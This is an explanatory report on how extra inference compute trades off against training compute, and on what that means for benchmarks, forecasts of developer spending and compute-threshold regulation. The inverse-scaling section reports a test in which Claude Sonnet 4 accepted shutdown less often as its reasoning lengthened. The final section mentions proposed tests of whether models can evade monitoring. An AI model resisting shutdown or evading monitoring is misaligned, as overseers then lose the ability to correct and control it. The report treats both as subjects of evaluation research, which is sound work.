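In all the curves, a run's score is that of its best submission. A run without feedback counts as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. This is the same measure as coverage, and a user would still have to find the right answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Solve rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct solutions. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among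 the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

### Resubmitting and starting again

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much letting a model resubmit helped, and whether one long run was better than ten runs with a tenth of the budget each.

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, feedback | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
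|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |

(For this table, a HealthBench answer counts as a success if it earns at least 0.38, the median score.)

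Feedback made by far the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get most of the benefit. Each "incorrect" response rules out one answer, which gives the model information that a person asking a real academic question couldn't provide. In ordinary software work, tests do provide that kind of feedback.

The results for ten short runs also measure coverage. The gains are largest on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where no program can check the answers, and much smaller on the three benchmarks with automatic tests, so a developer would struggle to get most of the benefit. The comparison also isn't quite at equal compute, because a single run that stops early doesn't use its whole budget. On the three benchmarks where models use tools, ten runs did better than one only near the limit, because each run needs many tokens to make progress.

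**Curves also change between model generations.** On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from starting again, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with one long run than with ten short ones. Newer models also scored higher at large budgets on most benchmarks, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They saved tokens less consistently. These trends are rough because they come from only six models, but a curve measured on older models may well have the wrong shape for newer ones.

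### Facts the model never learned

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without search or other tools. Questions in SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric ask for facts such as who won a particular award in 2010, while those in FRAMES require combining several facts. Most prompts told the model to answer only if it was sure and otherwise to say it didn't know.

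Longer reasoning had little effect on accuracy for most models. When o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, its accuracy barely changed on any of the three sets. The clearest exceptions were two Gemini 2.5 models, which improved largely because very short limits no longer cut off their reasoning. Their accuracy on SimpleQA also stopped rising beyond about 1,000 tokens.

False answers often became more common with longer reasoning. Between the lowest and highest settings on SimpleQA, their share rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5, mostly because the models attempted more questions. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had declined at the low setting. Suppose a model attempts 40 questions out of 100 and gets 20 right. If longer reasoning leads it to attempt 60 and it still gets 20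 right, its false answers double from 20 to 40, but a curve that shows only accuracy stays flat at 20%.

Grok-3 mini, by contrast, gave fewer false answers with more reasoning, but on SimpleQA 93% of the replies that stopped being false were refusals, not correct answers. Majority voting over up to 15 answers also reduced false answers for all five models tested, mostly because they refused more often, and it raised accuracy consistently for only one of them.

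### Why computation can't fill the gap

Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with an argument from information theory. Take a fact that nobody could work out from general patterns, such as a stranger's birthday. Whatever the model knows about it came from training and is stored in the parameters. The reasoning is generated from those parameters, and the final answer from the reasoning:

correct answer → parameters → reasoning → final answer.

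Each processing step can lose information about the correct answer but cannot add any, a result called the *data processing inequality*. It holds for one long chain of reasoning and for a thousand samples, because both only process what is already in the parameters.

A second result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely answers and the parameters contain I bits of information about which is correct, then

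accuracy ≤ (I + 1)/log₂ m.

With 1,000 possible answers and 3 bits of information, accuracy can't exceed 40%. With no information the limit is 10%, which is loose because guessing would be right only 0.1% of the time. The formula for this limit doesn't include the inference budget.

The argument doesn't count against long reasoning in mathematics, where the question already determines the answer and the model only has to work it out. It also doesn't imply that a model easily recalls everything it knows. GPT-5's score on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% with almost no reasoning to 41.4% with an average of about 480 tokens. On FRAMES it rose from 14.6% to 64.9% with about 680 tokens, partly because the model had declined three-quarters of the questions when it did almost no reasoning. A few hundred tokens were enough to retrieve and combine known facts, and further reasoning added little. A curve that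 starts at the "low" setting omits the steep initial rise.

Extra inference compute can have a different effect when a model can search, because search results bring in information from outside its parameters. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for facts that are hard to find. With a search tool, more inference compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without one, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised false answers by more than 10 percentage points. For factual work, curves measured with and without search therefore measure different things, even if the model and the questions are the same.

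### Knowledge and code need different models

If a model lacks a fact and has no search tool, the gap has to be fixed in training, and the best way to divide training compute between model size and data also depends on the skill. Roberts, who later led the Train-to-Test work, measured this with Chatterji and colleagues in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025). They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters, using nine training budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and found the best model size separately for factual questions and for code. At the same budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for code.

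This partly reflected the training text, of which about 58% was rich in facts and 20% was code. Increasing the share of either kind raised the best model size for that skill. But when the shares were equal, factual questions still needed more parameters than code did. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more room to store them.

The choice of test text therefore affects which model size counts as optimal. At the smallest budget, the best size differed by more than 30% depending on which general collection of text the researchers used to measure loss, and by almost 50% for some training mixes. At the three largest budgets, the difference still exceeded 10%. With compute fixed, a model 1.5 times as large is trained on two-thirds as much text, so its ratio of tokens to parameters falls by a factor of 2.25, for example from 20 to about 9.

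A moderate error in model size makes little difference. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the Chinchilla law, a model two-thirds of the best size needs only about 7% more training compute to reach the same loss. The larger risk is in using the much smaller, heavily overtrained models that are optimal for repeated sampling. Such a model suits coding, but it has less room for the facts needed to answer factual questions, and extra samples can't supply the missing ones. The Train-to-Test results are some evidence of this, since the best model for the simple knowledge task was larger than the best for the three reasoning tasks, though still heavily overtrained.

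Roberts and colleagues used code to represent all reasoning, but other kinds of reasoning may behave differently. They also varied the training mix only at the smallest compute budget, so their explanation for the difference between the two skills is less certain than the difference itself.

### Work that divides into steps

Before reasoning models, developers got longer reasoning by prompting for chain of thought. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that tested chain-of-thought prompting against answering directly.

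| Type of task | Average gain from chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|
| Manipulating symbols and running algorithms | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

"To CoT or Not to CoT?" tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly on math and symbolic reasoning. On the exam questions of MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's response.

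To see why, the researchers split problems into planning, such as turning a story into equations, and execution, such as solving them. Chain of thought helped mainly with execution, where the model has to keep track of intermediate results. A language model did better than with chain of thought when it wrote the plan and passed it to an ordinary solver program. Where such a solver exists, using it may be a better use of resources than generating a longer answer.

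With reasoning models, the gains now extend to more kinds of task. GPT-5's improvement on FRAMES is one example. On *PhageBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, most models did better with reasoning switched on, but Gemini 3 Flash got worse at predicting which bacterium a virus infects.

The steadiest gains still seem to come from tasks that resemble calculation. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026), models could run code as they reasoned, and budget forcing extended their reasoning by adding a word such as "let", "wait" or "check". This generally raised accuracy, most consistently in mathematics, ordering and optimisation. On other tasks accuracy was more likely to go up and down, especially with "wait" and "check". The 2024 finding therefore no longer describes everywhere that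 reasoning helps, but it is still a fair guide to where a smooth curve is likely.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A curve can also slope downwards. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find out when this happens. The simplest task is to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also contains irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of computer code.

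Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but as its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the mathematical distractions and to about 80% with the code. The models often tried to use everything in the prompt, and longer reasoning gave them more chances to do so. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by these distractions, but it did badly when a trivial question was worded like a famous paradox. Adding distractions to such questions improved its accuracy, apparently by making the paradox harder to recognise.

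In another task, closer to ordinary work, the models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Several other models did no worse with longer reasoning. Adding a few example students and their grades to the prompt largely removed the problem.

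Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. They asked models for more or less reasoning, and they separately drew five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method showed larger effects. On questions with five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. But a model may write more because it is already confused, so this doesn't prove that the extra length caused the errors. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, longer answers were clearly worse under the second method, while asking for more reasoning gave mixed results.

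The researchers also designed these tasks to produce failures. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the same models stayed accurate as reasoning grew longer, so the results don't suggest that long reasoning usually hurts. But real prompts contain irrelevant documents and misleading details that benchmark questions mostly lack, so a curve measured on benchmarks may be too optimistic for real prompts.

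Longer reasoning can change more than accuracy. In a test that asked models how they felt about being shut down, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning got longer. The share for o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety tests showed weak or noisy trends.

### A checklist for using a curve elsewhere

These results suggest five questions to ask before applying a published curve to a new task.

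1. Is the knowledge present? Put the relevant facts in the prompt for a sample of questions. If accuracy jumps, the model lacked them or couldn't recall them, and search or a larger model will probably help more than longer reasoning. Count false answers and refusals as well as correct answers.

2. Can anything check the answers? If not, a curve based on coverage or on the best of several submissions will promise too much, and even an imperfect verifier sets a ceiling. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that longer reasoning isn't itself the source of improvement. The extra computation has to produce varied, relevant attempts, and something reliable has to judge or combine them. Hariri and colleagues add that selection by tests, by votes and by a judge model need not improve at the same rate as the budget grows, so a curve for one is weak evidence about the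 others.

3. Can the work be split into steps? Compare answers with and without reasoning. A large gap suggests that there are intermediate results worth writing down. If there is hardly any gap, a bigger reasoning budget is unlikely to create one. Use real prompts, with their irrelevant details left in.

4. Does the budget lie in the measured range? This applies to training compute as well as inference compute, and to difficulty too. As Hariri and colleagues note, tasks that are too easy or uniformly too hard give a flat curve whatever the method. If the model already solves 95% of the new task, or almost none of it, a slope measured around 50% won't apply.

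5. Was the protocol the same? Check the tools, the feedback, the number of submissions and the rule for stopping. Check whether the tokens include what the model reads, and whether the score comes from its final answer or its best one.

If any answer is no or unknown, a small test on the new task is more informative than a careful extrapolation from the old one. Running two models with different amounts of training at two or three inference budgets each is enough to show roughly whether more inference closes the gap between them. The test also needs enough questions. With 100 questions and a success rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, but a test of that size can still detect only large gains. The 12-point gain that McFadyen and colleagues found on Humanity's Last Exam might be detectable,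 but a one-point gain would not be.

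## Using trade-off curves in forecasts

Forecasters use trade-off curves to estimate how developers will divide compute between training and inference, and how much more capable models will become with more inference compute. Both estimates depend heavily on how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute. The 2023 curves and the rougher estimates for reasoning models mostly put this between 1 and 2 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute.

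### The cheapest split

In 2024, Erdil worked out a rule for dividing compute in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Erdil started from the observation that a year of inference at OpenAI took roughly as much compute as training a model, although there was no obvious reason for the two amounts to be close. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained models on the order of 10 trillion tokens, and each training token takes three times as much compute as an inference token.

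The trade-off could give developers a reason to divide compute more evenly between training and inference. Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 zettaFLOP for inference, and that ten times more training compute would allow ten times less inference compute. The developer could then get the same performance with 10 zettaFLOP for each, or 20 in total instead of 101.

To find the best split in general, let C_train be training compute and C_life be lifetime inference compute, and suppose that β orders of magnitude of training compute trade for α of inference. For small changes, 1% less training then takes α/β percent more inference. At the cheapest split the saving and the extra cost cancel, so

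C_train = (α/β) × C_life,

and training gets α/(α + β) of the total.

At a trade-off rate of 1.45, the 2023 figure for repeated sampling with costly verification, training gets 59% of total compute. Its share is 50% at a rate of 1 and 67% at a rate of 2, because inference becomes a poorer substitute for training as the rate rises. Erdil rounded the rate to 1 and forecast roughly equal spending on training and inference. One would be more than ten times the other only if the rate were above 10 or below 0.1, and Erdil saw no evidence for rates that extreme.

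A developer who misses the best split between training and inference compute by a moderate amount needs slightly more total compute for the same performance. The table shows how much more, assuming a constant exchange rate between the two.

| Training's share | Extra compute, rate of 1 | Extra compute, rate of 1.45 | Extra compute, rate of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 107% | 154% |
| 20% | 25% | 44% | 67% |
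| 50% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| 80% | 25% | 12% | 5% |
| 90% | 67% | 39% | 22% |

At a rate of 1.45, any share between 40% and 75% uses at most 8% more compute than the optimal split. Real splits could therefore vary a lot even if every developer knew the curve and tried to follow it.

The rule also assumes that developers know future demand, that demand stays the same when they change the split, and that they can move freely along the curve. Erdil acknowledged that perfect foresight was unrealistic, and that limited memory bandwidth and the falling price of compute could both raise inference's share. He thought the biggest risk was that developers would run out of known techniques. A developer who has already used every method of saving inference compute can't rebalance any further, however much it spends on inference.

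Longer answers also complicate the rule, because resource use can grow faster than the number of tokens. In the earlier example with Qwen3-32B, 30 times as many tokens took about 340 times as many resources. If the extra inference went into longer answers that scaled the same way, a rate of 1.45 measured in tokens would be about 2.5 measured in resources, and training's best share would rise to 71%.

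The trade-off rate has to hold only near the developer's actual choice. This makes the rule more robust but harder to test, because the rate changes along most curves. For overtraining, the optimal share of compute for training falls from 86% at one end of the span to 14% at the other.

### What developers spend

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. It estimated that about $500 million of the R&D spending went to the final training runs for released models, and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final training runs also used a minority of R&D compute at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

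*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) breaks down newer figures from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing.

| Company and period | Final training runs | All R&D compute | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | not given | at least $1.20 billion | $1.02 to $1.14 billion |
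| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | not given | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 to $3.02 billion |

(The upper figures for serving users include an estimate of the most that free access to Claude could have cost. Anthropic's R&D figures include its own staff's use of Claude, which is also inference.)

If all R&D compute counts as training, training took 71% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, and its share at Anthropic rose from just over half to about two-thirds. These shares appear to fit the rule, as do rough figures for OpenAI in 2025. Epoch AI gives a projection of $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute that year and says that the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 is about triple its 2025 budget. These figures put the R&D share for 2025 at a little over half.

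But if we count only final training runs, training's share at OpenAI in 2024 was 20%. This count is fairer because a trade-off curve compares training one model for longer with running it for longer. An experiment that finds a better training recipe also helps later models, so it shifts the whole curve.

A training share of 20% doesn't refute the rule either. It would be the right choice at the point on the overtraining curve where saving 1% of inference compute takes 4% more training compute, and developers who overtrain heavily may well be near that point. But if the rule is compatible with both 20% and 71%, it predicts very little until someone measures the exchange rate at the developer's point on the curve.

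The rate is hard to infer from spending. Anthropic's figures would imply a rate of about 1.1 in early 2025 and 2.0 a year later, but the technology probably didn't change that much. Fast growth is a simpler explanation. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Suppose a company plans to spend equal amounts on training and running each model, but most of the running happens half a year after the training. With fourfold annual growth, budgets double in that time. The accounts for any period then combine training for the next, larger model with inference for the previous, smaller one, so training seems to take two-thirds of the total.

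Anthropic also said that it did not have enough compute to meet customer demand. Its spending on inference was therefore partly a result of the compute shortage, while the rule assumes that a developer serves all demand.

### What 30 times more inference replaces

The same exchange rate can convert extra inference compute into an equivalent increase in training compute. If people are willing to use 30 times more inference compute on each question, that is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 30^(1/rate).

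| Exchange rate | Training compute replaced by 30 times more inference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 times |
| 1.45 | about 10 times |
| 2 | about 5.5 times |

A forecaster can express this trade-off as a lead in time over other models. Suppose training compute grew fourfold a year and a user ran a model with 30 times more inference compute. The user would get a given level of performance about 20 months early if each order of magnitude of training compute saved required 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute, and about 15 months early if it required 2.

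The formula works only within the range the trade-off curve covers. At a rate of 1.45, it implies that 1,000 times more inference compute would replace 117 times more training compute, but the curve behind that rate spans only about one order of magnitude of training compute. Using 30 times more inference compute covers that whole range. Combining techniques might extend that range.

The gain is also hard to repeat. A question that costs 10 cents to answer costs $3 after one thirtyfold increase in inference compute and $90 after a second, unless inference gets cheaper in the meantime. The forecast applies only to tasks where more inference compute can substitute for more training compute, which excludes questions that depend on facts the model never learned.

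Epoch AI has also used the exchange rate to forecast economic output. The argument assumes that running twice as many copies of a model produces twice as much work. If one order of magnitude of training compute replaces c orders of inference, output is then proportional to

C_life × C_train^c.

Doubling both training and inference compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c), which is 4 if c is 1, because a developer with more chips can run more copies of a model and make each copy better. In a simple economic model where AI systems build more chips, growth keeps accelerating. Epoch AI puts c at around 1 with substantial uncertainty, and the effect of that uncertainty grows quickly in long forecasts. After ten doublings of both kinds of compute, output is about a million times larger if c is 1 and 24 million times larger if c is 1.45.

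This argument works even if the trade-off doesn't span many orders of magnitude, because the ratio of training to inference compute can stay within fixed bounds while both grow. The argument fails once more training no longer improves performance on the task. Epoch AI expects that to happen eventually for any good or service, since producing it must take some minimum amount of compute. The assumption about copies is more reasonable for many separate jobs than for one difficult problem, where a second copy may repeat the first one's mistakes.

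### Longer tasks and more expensive answers

The compute that models use per task has risen quickly since the first reasoning models. Part of the increase comes from people giving models bigger tasks, so a forecaster who reads all of it as a move along the trade-off curve would overstate that move. Epoch AI credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that even high initial costs should be compared with the cost of having people do the same work. This comparison separates the cost of bigger tasks from the cost of using more compute on the same task.

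Suppose a person charges $100 an hour, and a model does a one-hour job for $5.

| Case | Cost of a person | Cost of the model | Model's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original one-hour job | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| Eight-hour job, better model | $800 | $40 | 5% |
| Original job, eight times more inference | $100 | $40 | 40% |

The bill is eight times larger in both of the last two rows. In the second row, the model does eight times as much work at the same cost per hour of human work, which can happen repeatedly if models keep improving. In the third row, the user pays more for the same job, perhaps because the model needs several attempts to get it right. Trade-off curves measure only this exchange. Spending on the same job can't keep growing this way for long, because another eightfold increase would bring the cost to $320, more than three times what the person charges.

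A chart of tokens per task isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. A forecaster has to hold the task fixed or divide the model's cost by the cost of a person doing the same task. The second method requires a good estimate of human time, which is easier to get for a well-specified programming problem than for a project where people spend most of their time working out what the customer wants.

The distinction limits what we can conclude from Ord's finding that most of the gain from reasoning training came with longer answers. Ord compared two models on the same benchmarks, so users did pay more for the same questions. But harder questions can need more steps, and Epoch AI argues that tasks that became possible only after reinforcement learning often require long outputs whatever the method. The earlier model couldn't do those tasks, so it provides no cheaper alternative for comparison.

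### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A trade-off curve describes the models available at one time, and reaching the same performance later usually costs less. In Epoch AI's example from FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to reach an accuracy of roughly 27% in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million at low effort. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but the total cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost more.

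A threefold fall in eight months equals about a fivefold fall in a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the general trend is a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. Developers contribute to this trend by training small models to imitate larger ones, a technique called *distillation*, and by training models to reason more concisely. New chips also do more operations per dollar, and better software gets more tokens out of each chip.

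If the price of inference falls five- to tenfold a year, thirty times as much inference would cost what the original amount costs today within 18 to 25 months. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI system that can first do a complex programming job for $50,000. After two years, the same job would cost $500 if the cost falls tenfold a year, or $2,000 if it falls fivefold.

These figures probably overstate the fall in costs for ordinary work. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle on other tasks. Models may also need a minimum size to have strong general abilities, which would slow the trend. The FrontierMath example compares two models at one level of accuracy, so it can't show whether costs fall as quickly for harder work.

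Newer figures from Anthropic also show costs falling, but the reductions are smaller and the figures come from the company selling the models. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that typical costs were about 25% lower with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of each reduction came from a lower price.

Total spending can rise even as each task gets cheaper. Anthropic's compute bill has grown fourfold a year while the cost of a given capability has fallen, because more users are giving the models longer jobs. A forecast of total inference compute therefore needs separate estimates of the number of tasks, their length and the compute each one needs, and the trade-off curve helps only with the last estimate.

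### Why old curves mislead

In December 2026, Anthropic published evidence that training compute is a poor guide to recent progress. Kaplan (2026) released the company's pretraining losses over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use loss to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan objected that pretraining loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

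Figures for four OpenAI models show how large that omission is. They appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese summary of Kaplan's article. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

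A trade-off curve based on the Chinchilla law would rank GPT-4o and o3 nearly equal and GPT-4.5 above both. Part of o3's lead comes from longer answers, so the table doesn't measure the benefit of better training alone. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute.

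New training methods can shift a published trade-off curve or change its slope. Suppose a new method gets the same result from a third of the training compute. At an exchange rate of 1.45, that is equivalent to about five times more inference, so a forecaster using the old curve would overestimate the inference needed by a factor of about five. If the method helps every model equally, the slope and span stay the same and the correction is easy. But reinforcement learning also changes how much a model gains from longer reasoning, so forecasters have to measure the slope again.

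The other problem is that Ruiloba Portilla's curves group closed models by outside estimates of training compute, which may be wrong. If a model in the 10²⁶ FLOP group actually took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, it belongs in a different group. The same error in every estimate would leave the exchange rate unchanged, but there is no reason to expect that across companies.

Progress also seems to be speeding up for reasons that a compute-based curve can't capture. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that the use of AI in research was responsible. It cautioned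 that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks.

Compute is still important. McCandlish called it an essential basis for AI development, and experiments that lead to better algorithms use a lot of it. But in a forecast covering more than a year or so, ignoring algorithmic progress could easily cause a larger error than choosing the wrong exchange rate.

### Rules based on training compute

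Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a threshold amount of compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that such laws largely assume that more capable AI comes from bigger pretraining runs, while companies were already turning to inference-time reasoning. If inference compute can replace training compute, a developer could stay below the threshold and make up the lost capability by using more compute when running the model.

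At a rate of 1.45, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 28 times more inference compute to match one trained with 10²⁶. The smaller model needs this extra inference on every question, but training it takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP less. If the larger model uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per question, the smaller one uses an extra 2.7 × 10¹⁶, which adds up to the training saving only after more than three billion questions. A company with a popular service might reach that number, but a group that wants a model for a few thousand difficult problems won't, so it saves compute by staying below the threshold.

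The argument for keeping training-compute thresholds is that inference compute can replace only some training compute. A model trained with 10²³ FLOP probably can't match one trained with 10²⁶ through inference alone, because a thousandfold gap is at or beyond the limit of what combined techniques might make up on most tasks. Extra inference compute is also a less reliable substitute when the answers can't be checked. A regulator could therefore cover most models that could catch up this way by setting the threshold about ten times lower. Running many copies of a model with 28 times the usual inference compute also takes a lot of chips, which a regulator could monitor.

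A single adjustment to a compute threshold can account for inference scaling, which weakens the threshold by a limited amount, but better algorithms keep weakening it. If the training compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, with no extra inference. Distillation weakens the threshold further, because a developer can use a lot of inference compute once to generate good answers and then train a small model on them.

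Anthropic supported a California law, SB 53, and described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, outside the rules.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure about Claude really bad news for international agreements to limit AI that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, so the strongest ones could still have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

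One alternative is to regulate how a company uses all its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload, publish the share that goes to improving capabilities, and have outside auditors check the figures. In the paper's example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. This approach would cover the experiments that a threshold on single training runs leaves out, and it would count the inference companies use to generate training data. But customers could still run existing models for longer, so it wouldn't limit the gains the trade-off curves describe.

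According to IT之家, Kaplan prefers a mixture of measures, including benchmark scores after all training is complete, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the companies. Benchmark scores have the advantage of reflecting algorithmic progress. But a rule based on them would have to specify how much inference compute the model may use in the test, since a model that scores below the limit on a single attempt might exceed it with 30 times more compute.
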